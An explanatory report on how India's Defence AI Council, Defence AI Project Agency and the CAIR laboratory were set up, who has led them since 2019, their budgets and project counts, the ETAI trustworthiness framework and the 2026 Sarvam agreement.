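# Who leads India's Defence AI Council, Defence AI Project Agency and CAIR

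## What are the Defence AI Council, the Defence AI Project Agency and CAIR, and what may each decide?

India's Ministry of Defence created the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) with a single order on 8 February 2019 to bring artificial intelligence into the armed forces. The Defence Minister chairs the council, which deals with policy. The Secretary (Defence Production), a senior civil servant, heads the agency, which deals with standards, projects and their delivery. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) in Bengaluru is a military research laboratory that dates from 1986.

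### The ministry around them

The Defence Minister (Indian documents use the Hindi title, Raksha Mantri) is the cabinet minister in charge of the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *About Ministry* lists five departments under the minister: Defence, Military Affairs, Defence Production, Defence Research and Development, and Ex-Servicemen Welfare. A Finance Division under its own secretary works alongside them. The Defence Secretary runs the Department of Defence and, according to the Ministry of Defence (2023), coordinates the work of all five departments.

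The Department of Defence Production matters most for this subject because the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency both originated there. It oversees India's state-owned arms makers, called defence public sector undertakings (DPSUs). The department's *Mandatory Disclosures U/S 4(1)(b) of the RTI Act, 2005* lists 16 of them, including Bharat Electronics, Hindustan Aeronautics, several shipyards, and munitions and vehicle companies. The Secretary (Defence Production) runs the department with the help of an additional secretary and five joint secretaries.

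The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a headquarters under a chief. A joint body, Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), coordinates the three and makes its own AI agreements. In October 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Indian AI company Sarvam for projects across all three services, as IANS reported in *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Sarvam is to develop applications for operations, training and decision support, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026).

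CAIR belongs to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the ministry's network of laboratories. It is part of a cluster of laboratories under a Director General, described in DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)*. DRDO's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR)* lists the laboratory's duties as keeping up with basic research in AI, robotics and related fields and adapting the results for military use. Its director can therefore shape what the laboratory builds, but the job does not include making AI policy for the forces.

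### The task force of 2018

The council and the agency were first recommended by a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group. The Department of Defence Production set up the task force in early 2018, though sources differ on the month. The 2019 order refers to an order of 2 February 2018, while the ministry has since told Parliament that the task force dates from March.

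In the founding order, quoted in the defence magazine FORCE, officials described AI as "essentially a dual use technology" that could drive economic growth and provide military superiority. The task force's 18 members included the National Cyber Security Coordinator, officers from the three services, the head of Bharat Electronics, and people from the space and atomic energy establishments, universities and think tanks. The Ministry of Defence told the Lok Sabha (the lower house of Parliament) that they were to study how India could use AI for national security, look at what other leading countries were doing, identify priorities and make recommendations.

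The task force's aims had broadened by May. *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (FII News, 2018) listed eight goals that followed a workshop opened on 21 May by Nirmala Sitharaman, then Defence Minister. They included establishing a "tactical deterrent in the region", mitigating catastrophic risk, envisioning transformative future weapons, helping to keep non-state actors in check, and supporting peaceful and commercial uses of AI. The list is very mixed for a body with about five months to work, and most of it has no direct counterpart in the order issued the next year.

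Chandrasekaran's group handed its final report to Sitharaman on 30 June 2018, according to NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018). The fullest official summary of its advice came almost four years later, when the junior defence minister Ajay Bhatt answered a question in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house. Indian Defence Industries reprinted the reply as *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. In Bhatt's account the task force wanted the ministry to:

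- build AI into defence strategy;
- create the council and the agency;
- set up a data management framework, with an office and an officer to run it;
- expand the data centres and link up a network of test beds;
- work out terms for dealing with industry, start-ups and intellectual property;
- run AI courses in all defence training centres;
- provide 1,000 crore rupees a year for five years.

### The order of 8 February 2019

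The ministry acted on much of this seven months later. The Department of Defence Production's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), a four-page order signed by a deputy secretary, established both bodies. Because it is an executive order and not an Act of Parliament, the ministry can presumably change or close either body by issuing another order.

The order applies to nearly every organisation under the ministry: the three services and the Coast Guard, HQ IDS, the departments of Defence and Defence Production, DRDO with its laboratories, and the DPSUs. All of them are to embed AI in their strategies "in an appropriate manner", which leaves each organisation considerable discretion. Training centres are to work out what AI courses they need and offer them. The services are to pick suitable people for long courses up to doctoral level, and the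 ministry wanted staff to take internships and sabbaticals at leading AI companies.

The order omits two of the task force's proposals, a central data management office and a network of test beds, although the agency may spend money on infrastructure and on preparing data. The services later appointed their own data management officers, according to Bhatt's reply. In written evidence to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, published in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the ministry still listed test standards and national test ranges for AI among the things India needed to establish.

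The order fills the seats on the two bodies as follows.

| | Defence AI Council | Defence AI Project Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence Minister | Secretary (Defence Production) |
| Member secretary | Secretary (Defence Production) | Additional Secretary (Defence Production) |
| Three services | The three service chiefs | Three representatives of the service headquarters |
| HQ IDS | Its chief | Representatives |
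| DRDO | Secretary, DRDO | Representatives |
| DPSUs | No seat | Representatives |
| Other officials | Defence Secretary, Financial Adviser (Defence Services), National Cyber Security Coordinator | None |
| Outsiders | "Eminent representatives" of industry and academia | The same |

In Indian committees, a member secretary convenes the meetings and handles the paperwork. The order doesn't specify how many outside members either body should have or how they are chosen. It also has no seat for the Department of Military Affairs, because the ministry created that department later in 2019.

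### What the council may decide

The council has ten members by office, and between them they command or manage almost everything the ministry does. If they agree on something, few people in the ministry are in a position to refuse. Their formal powers are softer than that rank suggests. The Department of Defence Production gave the council seven responsibilities:

1. to make AI adoption part of defence strategy;
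2. to give strategic direction to the change that AI brings to defence;
3. to guide data sharing and deal with the problems it raises;
4. to guide the building of partnerships with industry;
5. to review recommendations on acquiring technology and start-ups;
6. to review whether the use of AI in defence is ethical, safe, secure and respectful of privacy;
7. to set policies, together with other government institutions and industry, that deter social and technological misuse.

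Most of these duties are to guide or review. Only the last expressly lets the council set policy, and that policy concerns misuse. The council may also review the need for funds from time to time and adjust it.

On paper, the sixth item makes the council the ministry's highest forum for the ethics of military AI. But the order sets no criteria for an ethics review, doesn't list the systems that must go through one, and gives the council no express power to stop a project that fails. Whether the review has any force would depend on the minister who chairs the council, who could presumably use ministerial authority to halt a project anyway.

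The council must meet twice a year, with extra meetings as needed. That schedule is reasonable for setting direction but too slow for supervising projects, a job the ministry gave to the agency.

### What the agency may decide

The agency must take "all such steps as necessary" to carry out the order. It has ten specific responsibilities, which are more concrete than the council's. It must choose a preferred technology stack, the common set of hardware and software layers that the ministry's AI projects should run on. It must also adopt standards for developing and delivering AI projects and adapt the operating procedures to match. It reviews how the ministry sorts and ranks possible uses of AI, including the release of money as projects reach their milestones.

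It also writes two policies that are important to companies. One covers intellectual property, mainly who owns what a contractor builds, and the other covers how the ministry selects and contracts with strategic industry partners. The remaining tasks concern whether projects arrive on time and on budget, how the forces plan to scale them up, whether there are enough skilled people, and how to encourage the use of AI in existing systems where it shows a benefit.

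So the agency can set the rules for projects and check their progress. It has no clear authority to make a service adopt a finished system, though it reviews the adoption plan "with the user groups". Its power over industry partners covers the policy for choosing them. The order does not require every agreement to go through the agency, and HQ IDS signed with Sarvam in its own name.

The ministry has more recently described the agency in terms that suggest a coordinator. In written evidence to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, it said the agency works to speed up AI adoption and to help the service headquarters and the DPSUs find uses for AI and take up projects together. It also mentioned data sharing, data analysis and infrastructure. It did not mention the 2019 powers over standards, intellectual property and contracts, but that may mean little, because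 the committee had asked a narrower question about how AI models learn from officers' field experience.

### The planned budget

The ministry was to give the agency 100 crore rupees a year for five years. A crore is ten million, so this is one billion rupees, or roughly 14 million US dollars at the exchange rate of early 2019. Each service headquarters was also to earmark 100 crore a year for AI applications over the same period, out of its existing annual allocation. With three service headquarters the sum is:

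100 + (3 × 100) = 400 crore rupees a year, or 2,000 crore over five years.

The task force had wanted 1,000 crore a year, or 5,000 crore in all, according to Bhatt's official written reply of March 2022. The Lokmat Times's *AI roadmap for defence PSUs* gives the same figure, but it is reporting on that reply, so it confirms the reply's wording but isn't independent evidence of what the task force wrote.

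On these figures, the ministry planned for 40 per cent of what its advisers had recommended. That includes 300 crore, out of the 400, that the services already had. Including it is fairer than leaving it out, because the task force also meant its 1,000 crore to come out of the yearly defence budget.

The law firm Economic Laws Practice, in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Indian Defence Services* (2019), thought 100 crore a year too little for one of the world's largest militaries and expected that the budget would have to rise significantly. Its summary leaves out the services' share of the plan, so it understates the total by three quarters. The criticism still partly applies to the agency, which was to receive a quarter of the money. The rest stayed with the services, and an agency that must set common standards has less leverage over projects it does not fund.

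The 100 crore became the standing figure. In August 2022 the government still described it as the yearly sum for the armed forces' AI projects, in the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). The order does not cover funding after the fifth year.

### Leaders by virtue of another office

Nobody is appointed to lead either body.

Whoever is defence minister heads the council, and whoever is Secretary (Defence Production) heads the agency. The order gives the agency no full-time chief executive and no staff of its own. The member secretary, who would normally keep the work moving between meetings, is the department's additional secretary and has other duties.

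One argument for this arrangement is that a minister can settle a dispute between the services over data, which a lower-ranking specialist could not. Another is that the Secretary (Defence Production) already oversees the DPSUs that carry out many of the projects, and can press them directly.

The arrangement also has fairly clear drawbacks. Both leaders have large jobs apart from AI, and either may leave for reasons unrelated to it. The Secretary (Defence Production) heads the agency and is also member secretary of the council that guides it, so the same official prepares the meetings at which the council would discuss the agency's work. When the agency checks whether a DPSU has delivered on time, the Secretary is judging a company that the Secretary's own department oversees. The service chiefs and the Financial Adviser could ask hard questions in the council, but the order provides for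 no outside audit of the agency and no published report.

CAIR's director, by contrast, runs a laboratory full-time. The director is not automatically a member of the council or the agency, where the Secretary of DRDO and DRDO's representatives speak for all its laboratories.

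## Who has led the council and the agency since 2019?

Two defence ministers have chaired the Defence AI Council, one of them for all but the council's first four months. Five civil servants have led the Defence AI Project Agency, and its head has changed six times. For more than a third of the agency's existence, its head was probably also running another department.

### The council's chairs

Nirmala Sitharaman was Defence Minister when the ministry issued the order of 8 February 2019. Rajnath Singh succeeded her at the end of May, when a new government took office after the general election. He was still Defence Minister in November 2026, according to Prokerala's *Scientist Jagannath Nayak named as new DRDO Chairman* (2026).

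| Chair of the council | From | To | Time in the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nirmala Sitharaman | 8 February 2019 | 30 May 2019 | Under 4 months |
| Rajnath Singh | 30 May 2019 | In office in November 2026 | About 7½ years |

The order requires only two meetings a year, so Sitharaman may have left before she could chair one. Nearly all of the council's record dates from Singh's time as chair, so turnover in the chair does not explain any lack of direction.

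### The agency's heads

The Secretary (Defence Production) normally comes from the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service. Its officers belong to a state cadre and move between state and central government. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, headed by the Prime Minister, approves the appointment. When it has no permanent candidate ready, it can give the post to another department's secretary as an "additional charge", alongside their own job.

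| Head of the agency | Basis | From | To | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Kumar | Full-time | 8 February 2019 (secretary since December 2017) | August 2019 | 6 |
| Subhash Chandra | Full-time | August 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 4 |
| Ajay Kumar | Additional charge | 31 December 2019 | February 2020 (exact day not established) | 2 |
| Raj Kumar | Full-time | February 2020 (exact day not established) | 30 November 2021 | 21 |
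| Ajay Kumar | Additional charge | 30 November 2021 | 31 October 2022 (inferred) | 11 |
| Giridhar Aramane | Additional charge | 1 November 2022 | August 2024 (inferred) | 21 |
| Sanjeev Kumar | Full-time | August 2024 (exact day not established) | In office on 1 September 2026 | 28, if still in post in December |

Ajay Kumar had run the department since 1 December 2017, after a month without a secretary, as Business Standard reported at the time. He was therefore in charge while the task force worked and when the order was issued, and he became the agency's first head. He trained as an electrical engineer and had been an additional secretary in the electronics and information technology ministry, according to PSU Watch's *Dr Ajay Kumar again gets additional charge of Secretary Defence Production*.

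The government made Kumar Defence Secretary in August 2019 and named Chandra as his successor at Defence Production, as The Week reported in *Ajay Kumar appointed new defence secretary* (2019). The Defence Secretary has a seat on the council, so Kumar was always a member of the council, the head of the agency, or both until he retired in October 2022.

Chandra retired on the last day of 2019. Zee News' *Defence Secretary Ajay Kumar gets additional charge of Secretary, Defence Production Dept* reports that Kumar took back his old post as an additional charge but was on leave for the first three days of January. Barun Mitra, a special secretary in the department, covered both of Kumar's jobs. Mitra was therefore technically head of the agency for those three days, though the table leaves him out.

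Raj Kumar, the next full-time secretary, came from the Employees' State Insurance Corporation, where he was director general, according to Sinha's *Raj Kumar IAS appointed as Secretary- Dept of Defence Production, GoI*. A press digest kept by the food-safety regulator, FSSAI (2020), dates the appointment to February 2020. He left because his home state, Gujarat, asked for him back. PSU Watch called the recall "unanticipated" and dated the order that followed to Tuesday 30 November. It doesn't give the year, but 30 November fell on a Tuesday in 2021.

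The same report lists Ajay Kumar's full-time term as ending in January 2019 and his first additional charge as running from December 2020 to February 2021. Both are probably errors. The first would mean he had left before the order, but The Week described him as the serving secretary seven months later. The second is a year off from the date of Chandra's retirement.

Kumar was due to retire on 31 October 2022, according to The Pioneer's *Defence & Steel Ministries get new secretaries* (2022). Giridhar Aramane, until then secretary of the roads ministry, replaced him as Defence Secretary the next day and also took charge of Defence Production, as PSU Watch reported in *Giridhar Aramane (IAS) assumes the office of Defence Secretary*. He was to hold the second post until the government found a regular secretary. The next regular appointment to that post on record is Sanjeev Kumar's, reported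 in Business Today's *Govt appoints Rajesh Kumar Singh as Defence Secretary* (16 August 2024). Aramane therefore probably did both jobs for about 21 months.

Sanjeev Kumar chaired the Airports Authority of India before his appointment. Like Ajay Kumar, he has an engineering background, in electronics and communications, according to The Secretariat's *Bureautrack*, a site that follows civil servants' postings. *Bureautrack* lists his start date as 2 July 2025, nearly a year after his appointment. Such a long delay would be unusual, so the date may be an error.

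He is very likely still the agency's head in December 2026. The latest dated evidence is from 1 September 2026, when he briefed Rajnath Singh on the performance of the state-owned arms makers, as Aviation & Defence Universe reported in *Rajnath Singh urges DPSUs to focus on timely delivery* (2026). The government's web directory, IGOD's *Department of Defence Production (DDP)*, also lists him as secretary, without a date. SP's MAI's *Appointments* (2026) lists no successor between June and early November, although it mostly covers military officers and company executives and could have missed one. He was born in October 1970, so he won't reach the usual retirement age of 60 until 2030.

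It is less clear who ran the agency from day to day, because the additional secretaries who have served as its member secretary since 2019 could not be identified. Mitra's post of special secretary ranks above additional secretary, and it is unclear whether he also handled the agency's business.

### What the turnover could mean

About 94 months passed between the order and early December 2026. Dividing by the seven spells in the table gives:

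94 ÷ 7 ≈ 13 months

Counting Ajay Kumar's three spells as one tenure raises the average to about 19 months. The six completed spells averaged about 11 months. All of these figures depend on Sanjeev Kumar having started in August 2024 and still being in post.

The agency's heads have served an average of 13 months, so a three-year AI project would see three or four of them. This turnover is awkward because the agency reviews the release of money as projects reach their milestones, and the secretary who agreed to a milestone will often have left by the time it falls due. Common standards and an intellectual property policy also take years to establish, and a new secretary with 16 companies to learn about has plenty of reasons to postpone them. None of the known reasons for these departures involved AI: Ajay Kumar was promoted and later retired, Chandra retired, and Gujarat recalled Raj Kumar.

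The long periods when officials led the agency as an additional charge, alongside another post, may have mattered more than how many people led it. From November 2021 to August 2024, the agency apparently had no head who worked full-time even on defence production, let alone on AI. Together with the short gap in early 2020, this covers nearly half of the first five years after the order, the period for which the ministry had planned the agency's funding.

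A Defence Secretary, however, has more influence with the services than a Secretary (Defence Production), so Ajay Kumar and Aramane could perhaps settle in one conversation what a full-time head would have had to negotiate. Ajay Kumar's long involvement also gave the agency some institutional memory. It is not known whether the leadership changes delayed any project.

The double role had an effect on the council too: for those 33 months nine people filled its ten official seats.

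### Who sits for DRDO?

Another of the council's seats, which the order gives to the "Secretary, DRDO", became ambiguous in 2026. In 2019 the title clearly referred to one person, who was both chairman of DRDO and secretary of the Department of Defence Research and Development, the ministry department above DRDO. The government had created the department in 1980 to separate DRDO from Defence Production, and from 1982 its regular secretary was also DRDO's chairman, according to Business Standard's *Jagannath Nayak appointed DRDO chairman; defence secretary to head DDR&D* (2026).

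Samir V. Kamat, the last person to hold both posts under that arrangement, left on 31 May 2026 after two one-year extensions. Two days earlier, the Appointments Committee had given both posts to the Defence Secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, as an additional charge until it found a regular successor. Newswav's *Defence Secretary given additional charge of DRDO Chairman* (2026) quotes the order, and DRDO's *Our Team* lists Singh in both roles. Singh was therefore DRDO's chairman while also running the Department of Defence, although some reports describe the chairmanship as vacant for the six months after Kamat left.

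A Defence Secretary had stood in as DRDO chairman before, when Sanjay Mitra held the post for about three months in 2018.

On 1 December 2026 the Appointments Committee named Jagannath Nayak, a missile scientist who led DRDO's missile laboratories from Hyderabad, as chairman "in the rank and pay of Secretary". It kept Singh as secretary of the research department until 31 October 2027 or further orders. Singh's term as Defence Secretary also ends that day, after an extension that Business Standard reported in *Centre extends Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh's tenure by one year* (2026).

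Rana (2026), in *Missile scientist Nayak to head DRDO after six-month vacancy*, noted that the order gives no reason for the split. She explained that the split matters because, under the government's rules, the research department oversees the direction and administration of DRDO's laboratories and projects, as well as its staff and spending. Webindia123 reported in *All are being processed at highest levels* (2026) that Singh had outlined a restructuring of DRDO in October. He may have kept the secretaryship to help him carry it out, though this is speculation.

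It is unclear whether Singh or Nayak now holds the DRDO seat on the council. No revised order has come to light, so the answer has to be inferred from the 2019 wording. A literal reading slightly favours Singh, who controls the department and is the only one of the two with the title of secretary, although Nayak has a secretary's rank and leads DRDO, the organisation the order names. The purpose of the seat favours Nayak, because Singh already sits on the council as Defence Secretary and a second seat for him would leave DRDO's scientists without their own chief as a member. The minister could invite Nayak in any case, and the ministry could settle the question with a one-line amendment.

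The council's military members changed in the same months. According to SP's MAI, General Dhiraj Seth became Army chief on 30 June, Air Marshal Tejinder Singh took over HQ IDS on 1 July, and Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit became Air Force chief on 31 October. Counting the DRDO seat, at least four of the ten seats changed hands in five months.

### What the leaders have said

Rajnath Singh often stresses self-reliance. He told the Society of Indian Defence Manufacturers on 27 October 2025 that Indian-made equipment had raised the country's reputation during Operation Sindoor, India's military campaign against targets in Pakistan that May. He urged private companies to put more into research, make individual subsystems and components, and dominate supply and maintenance, according to Rajnath Singh's website (2025). In January 2026 he asked DRDO's scientists to think of "survival of the fastest"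 and not only of the fittest, because the battlefield was changing so quickly, a report in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026) said.

In August 2026 he approved the transfer of all DRDO's conventional missile technology to Indian industry, with companies competing to become production partners, as Rana reported. At the September review of the state-owned companies, he pressed for on-time delivery and called their progress "a national security imperative". This is relevant to the agency's work because those companies are handling many of the ministry's AI projects.

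Sanjeev Kumar has spoken of moving from conventional development to design-led work with young innovators, according to a summary of his remarks on the page for the Department of Defence Production's *National Defence Industries Conclave (NDIC) 2026* (2026). This fits an agency meant to bring in start-ups, and may also reflect how little of India's AI talent works for the older arms makers.

All these remarks concern weapons and industry in general, so they do not show what either man thinks about human control over AI weapons, or how Singh would use the ethics review that the order assigns to his council.

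Singh has been more definite about money. In November 2026 he called financial resources the biggest need for modernisation and put the 2026–27 defence budget at 7.85 lakh crore rupees (785,000 crore), Prokerala reported. The 100 crore rupees a year that the ministry planned for the agency in 2019 would be about 0.013 per cent of that budget.

The clearest AI policy from his time as minister is on procurement. The ministry's 2020 procedure for acquiring major equipment has dedicated provisions for AI, robotics, cyber and space technology, according to an explainer from PIB, the government's press office. The procedure also seeks to bring in start-ups and smaller firms through relaxed licensing and Innovations for Defence Excellence, a scheme that supports new defence technology. The armed services can therefore buy AI systems through the ordinary procurement channel.

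## What have the council and the agency produced?

India's defence ministry launched 75 AI products at a symposium in July 2022, and by August the country's state-owned arms makers had completed 40 of the 70 AI projects planned for them. No later official count has been found, nor has a date for any meeting of the Defence AI Council or a figure for the Defence AI Project Agency's spending. Other parts of the ministry handle much of the newer work, including a five-year agreement with the company Sarvam.

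### The project counts

All the official counts date from a period of about four months in 2022.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2022 | 26 of 61 projects completed | AI projects in the roadmaps of the DPSUs |
| 11 July 2022 | 75 products launched, over 100 projects in development | Work by the services, DRDO, the DPSUs, start-ups and private companies |
| 1 August 2022 | 40 of 70 projects completed | AI projects in the roadmaps of the DPSUs |

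The March and August figures come from Ajay Bhatt's written replies to the Rajya Sabha. Indian Defence Industries reprinted the March reply, and the Press Information Bureau published the August reply. The figures are comparable because both count the same kind of project. In 18 weeks the companies finished 14 projects and took on nine more, which raised the completed share from 43 to 57 per cent.

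The pace rose sharply. The companies finished the first 26 projects in the 37 months after the 2019 order, about 0.7 a month, and then completed more than three a month. They may have hurried to have something to show at the symposium, or projects that began together may have finished together. A looser definition of "completed" may also have been applied, since Bhatt didn't define the word in either reply.

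The July figure is much broader. According to Rajnath Singh's website, the 75 products came from four years of work, starting before the council and the agency existed. Some are presumably also among the 40 completed DPSU projects, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Ajay Kumar, then Defence Secretary and head of the agency, told the symposium that the ministry had carried out the task force's recommendations through the council. He credited the products to the services, DRDO, the DPSUs and industry. The DPSU roadmaps are probably the output most closely tied to the agency, because the agency's head also runs the department that oversees those companies. But Bhatt did not tell Parliament that the agency had written the roadmaps or paid for the projects.

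The ministry gave no new total in its evidence to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, published in March 2026. It listed six "new domains" in which companies, universities and start-ups were doing research: AI platform automation, cyber security, human behavioural analysis, lethal autonomous weapons, logistics and simulators. All six had already appeared in the ministry's list of domains for the products it launched in 2022. An official may have reused an old list, or some of the 2022 launches may have been early versions of products still in the laboratory.

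### Completed projects and systems in service

A completed project can be a prototype that works in a demonstration. None of the counts covers the steps a service normally has to take before soldiers depend on it: trying it out, getting approval to buy it, signing a contract and training people to use it.

At the symposium, the ministry screened presentations of three DPSU products. Business Standard described them in almost the same words as the minister's website, so its report does not independently confirm the website's descriptions. The table also includes two DRDO systems from the ministry's evidence to the committee.

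| Product | Builder | What it does | Evidence that a service uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice transcription and analysis software | Bharat Electronics | Turns speech into text and analyses it | None found |
| Driver fatigue monitoring system | Bharat Earth Movers | Monitors drivers for fatigue | None found |
| Weld inspection software | Garden Reach Shipbuilders & Engineers | Evaluates welding defects in X-ray images | None found |
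| Face recognition under disguise | DRDO | Identifies disguised people and raises alerts at sensitive sites | Partial |
| Portable speech translator | DRDO | Translates spoken Mandarin into Hindi or English without a network | Partial |

The evidence for the two DRDO systems is partial. The committee asked which AI applications the forces were using for surveillance, intelligence and warfare. The ministry named face recognition and speech and text translation, but didn't say whether it meant the DRDO products, which units had them or how many it had bought.

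The ministry promoted the three DPSU products for both their civilian market and their military value. They are sensible industrial tools, and the shipyard that built the weld software is its most likely user. Its use there would benefit the Navy, but this is far less than the "military superiority" that officials had in mind in 2019.

Other projects are at different stages between research and use. DRDO's engineering establishment has completed a project on layered perimeter surveillance, but the ministry did not tell the committee whether any border unit has the system. DRDO's missile researchers have field-tested AI for missile applications. Another DRDO laboratory already uses machine learning to forecast avalanches in the Himalaya. The Air Force's UDAAN unit was developing software for campaign planning and other tasks in 2022, according to Bhatt's August reply.

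### Meetings

No meeting appears to have a date on public record, though two a year from February 2019 to December 2026 would make about 15.

The same minister chairs the Defence Acquisition Council, which approves major purchases, and the government publicises that council's work. On 29 December 2025, it announced that the acquisition council had cleared proposals worth 79,000 crore rupees, and it named several of the weapons, according to News On AIR's *Centre clears Rs 79,000 crore defence proposals* (2025). Announcing the date of a Defence AI Council meeting would reveal less than naming weapons does, so secrecy about AI systems does not fully explain why its meetings go unannounced.

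A less suspicious explanation is that the AI council mostly guides and reviews, while the acquisition council makes decisions worth billions of dollars, which make news. The AI council may have met regularly in private. Kumar's remarks in 2022 suggest that it had done some work by then, and the ministry still described future plans as "built on DAIC/DAIPA" in its evidence to the committee. The lack of dates is weak evidence that the council has been idle, though it more strongly suggests that nobody outside the ministry can check.

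### Money

Bhatt's August 2022 reply says that the Ministry of Defence "earmarked", or set aside, 100 crore rupees a year for the agency. That does not establish that finance officials released the money or that the agency spent it. No figures for releases or spending have been found, nor has any decision to renew the funding after the planned five years ended in early 2024. The annual reports of the ministry and of the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, may contain figures missing from the answers to Parliament.

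How India budgets for defence technology may explain part of the gap. The Takshashila Institution's *New Tech, New Tenacity, Old Tensions?* notes that, before 2026, the only separate budget head Parliament's defence committee had mentioned was for the Technology Development Fund, a DRDO scheme that gives grants to smaller companies and start-ups. If the agency's money has no separate head, outsiders cannot trace it through the budget. The committee has also pressed for a modernisation fund that would keep unspent capital from returning to the treasury each year. Without such a fund, any capital the agency had not spent by the end of a financial year would presumably have gone back too.

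Over three years, the Technology Development Fund approved 12 projects in areas such as AI, quantum computing and robotics, worth 23.61 crore rupees in total, according to The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds*. That is about 2 crore a project and 8 crore a year. If the agency really spent 100 crore a year, it was a much larger source of money for military AI than the fund, and it would be odd for so little of that spending to be visible.

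### Standards and training

The agency's most distinctive job was to choose a common technology stack and set standards for AI projects. No published stack or set of standards has come to light. The ministry told the committee that India still needed to adopt open technical standards. It also wanted a classified network for defence data and computing, shared stores of Indian-built models, secure hardware supplies, and stronger safety, ethics and accountability for AI in combat. Several of these overlap with what the council and the agency were supposed to guide or provide from 2019.

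Training has gone better, or at least there is a figure for it. By August 2022 the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology had trained more than 1,000 professionals in AI and machine learning through certified courses. According to Bhatt's March reply, the services had set up an AI sub-committee and a joint working group, written data policies and sent officers on courses. The 2019 order called for this kind of training, but the services and institutes provided it, and some of it might have happened anyway.

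### The ETAI Framework

The most substantial public document on the safety of Indian military AI is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework, which comes with guidelines for the armed forces. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior military officer as Chief of Defence Staff, launched it in New Delhi on 17 October 2024 with DRDO chairman Samir V. Kamat, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal.

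The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) and later accounts give five principles:

- reliability and robustness;
- safety and security;
- transparency;
- fairness;
- privacy.

Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024), a briefing for civil service candidates, describes ETAI as a risk-based assessment framework. Under such a framework, systems that could do more harm generally face stricter checks, so a program that summarizes reports would need less scrutiny than one that picks out targets. R. Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, writes in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) that the criteria apply throughout a system's development, but does not describe the individual tests or the scores a system must reach.

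The ministry told the committee that DRDO was also developing a toolkit and a method for checking trustworthiness. It mentioned human oversight of critical operations, and logging and monitoring after a system enters use. It is still unclear who carries out an assessment, whether a service must obtain one before deployment, and who can stop a system that fails. In its advice to the committee, the ministry recommended adopting "ETAI Framework or other" frameworks, which doesn't sound like a binding rule. The list of principles in that advice also left out privacy, possibly by mistake.

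It is unclear whether the Defence AI Council had any part in ETAI, although its duty to review ethics and safety made it a natural body to issue such a framework. Chauhan credited the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory, with developing it, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*. The 2019 order gives the Chief of Defence Staff no seat on the council, because the post did not yet exist. Kamat did have a seat, so the council could easily have discussed the framework before the launch, but the public accounts of the launch do not mention any such discussion.

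India has since used the framework in its diplomacy. On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a Lok Sabha member from the governing party, spoke for India in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. She said India had a domestic framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on principles including reliability, safety and transparency. She added that India had co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June (IANS, *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*, 2026). The IANS report does not give the number of systems that DRDO or the services have assessed with the framework.

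Any such framework is hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. At the 2022 symposium, Rajnath Singh said India should go further in putting AI into unmanned aircraft "so that we can develop autonomous weapon systems". In the same speech, he called for early thought about the ethics and dangers of AI.

The ministry told the committee that autonomous weapons could extend the battlefield and keep soldiers out of dangerous missions. But it conceded that machine learning does not allow "verified decision making" and is likely to produce unintended outcomes, and it favoured semi-automatic control, with AI recommending an action. This position is fairly cautious, but it was only an answer to a committee and does not bind the services.

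ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) pointed out that the report names no body to oversee lethal autonomous weapons. The Defence AI Council was an obvious candidate, but the ministry did not mention it when the committee asked about the risks. The committee then recommended guardrails for AI in defence, according to Vision IAS's *Standing Committee Report on Impact of the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

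### The Sarvam agreement and other channels

HQ IDS signed an agreement with Sarvam in October 2026 that is potentially bigger than anything known to have come from the agency. It runs for five years, according to PTI's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Sarvam is to install applications and provide technical support for them. HQ IDS facilitates the work, which will consist of several projects.

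The services will share foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), tools for building AI agents, and systems for interpreting maps and images. According to IANS, the focus areas include decision support, finding targets, and combining data along the chain from sensor to weapon, with people overseeing operational decisions. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) reports that HQ IDS spoke of secure and scalable Indian AI and listed research, training and knowledge management among the areas of cooperation.

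These reports mention neither the council nor the agency. HQ IDS has seats on both, so the two bodies may have known about the agreement or even approved it. A common set of models and tools for all three services looks very much like the technology stack that the agency was supposed to choose. If Sarvam's models become the standard, HQ IDS will in effect have chosen the stack, whatever the agency has decided. A memorandum of understanding usually sets out intentions and leaves purchases to later contracts, so the agreement is not yet evidence that any systems are in service.

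Sarvam was also among the start-ups discussing a 300 crore rupee defence AI centre with the ministry in April 2026. Kaur (2026), in *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub*, relied on unnamed sources and described the plan as at an early stage. The centre would build surveillance and intelligence tools and serve as a testing ground. The 300 crore rupees is three times what the ministry planned to give the agency each year. Kaur did not mention the council or the agency either, and it is unclear whether the October agreement replaced the plan or grew out of it.

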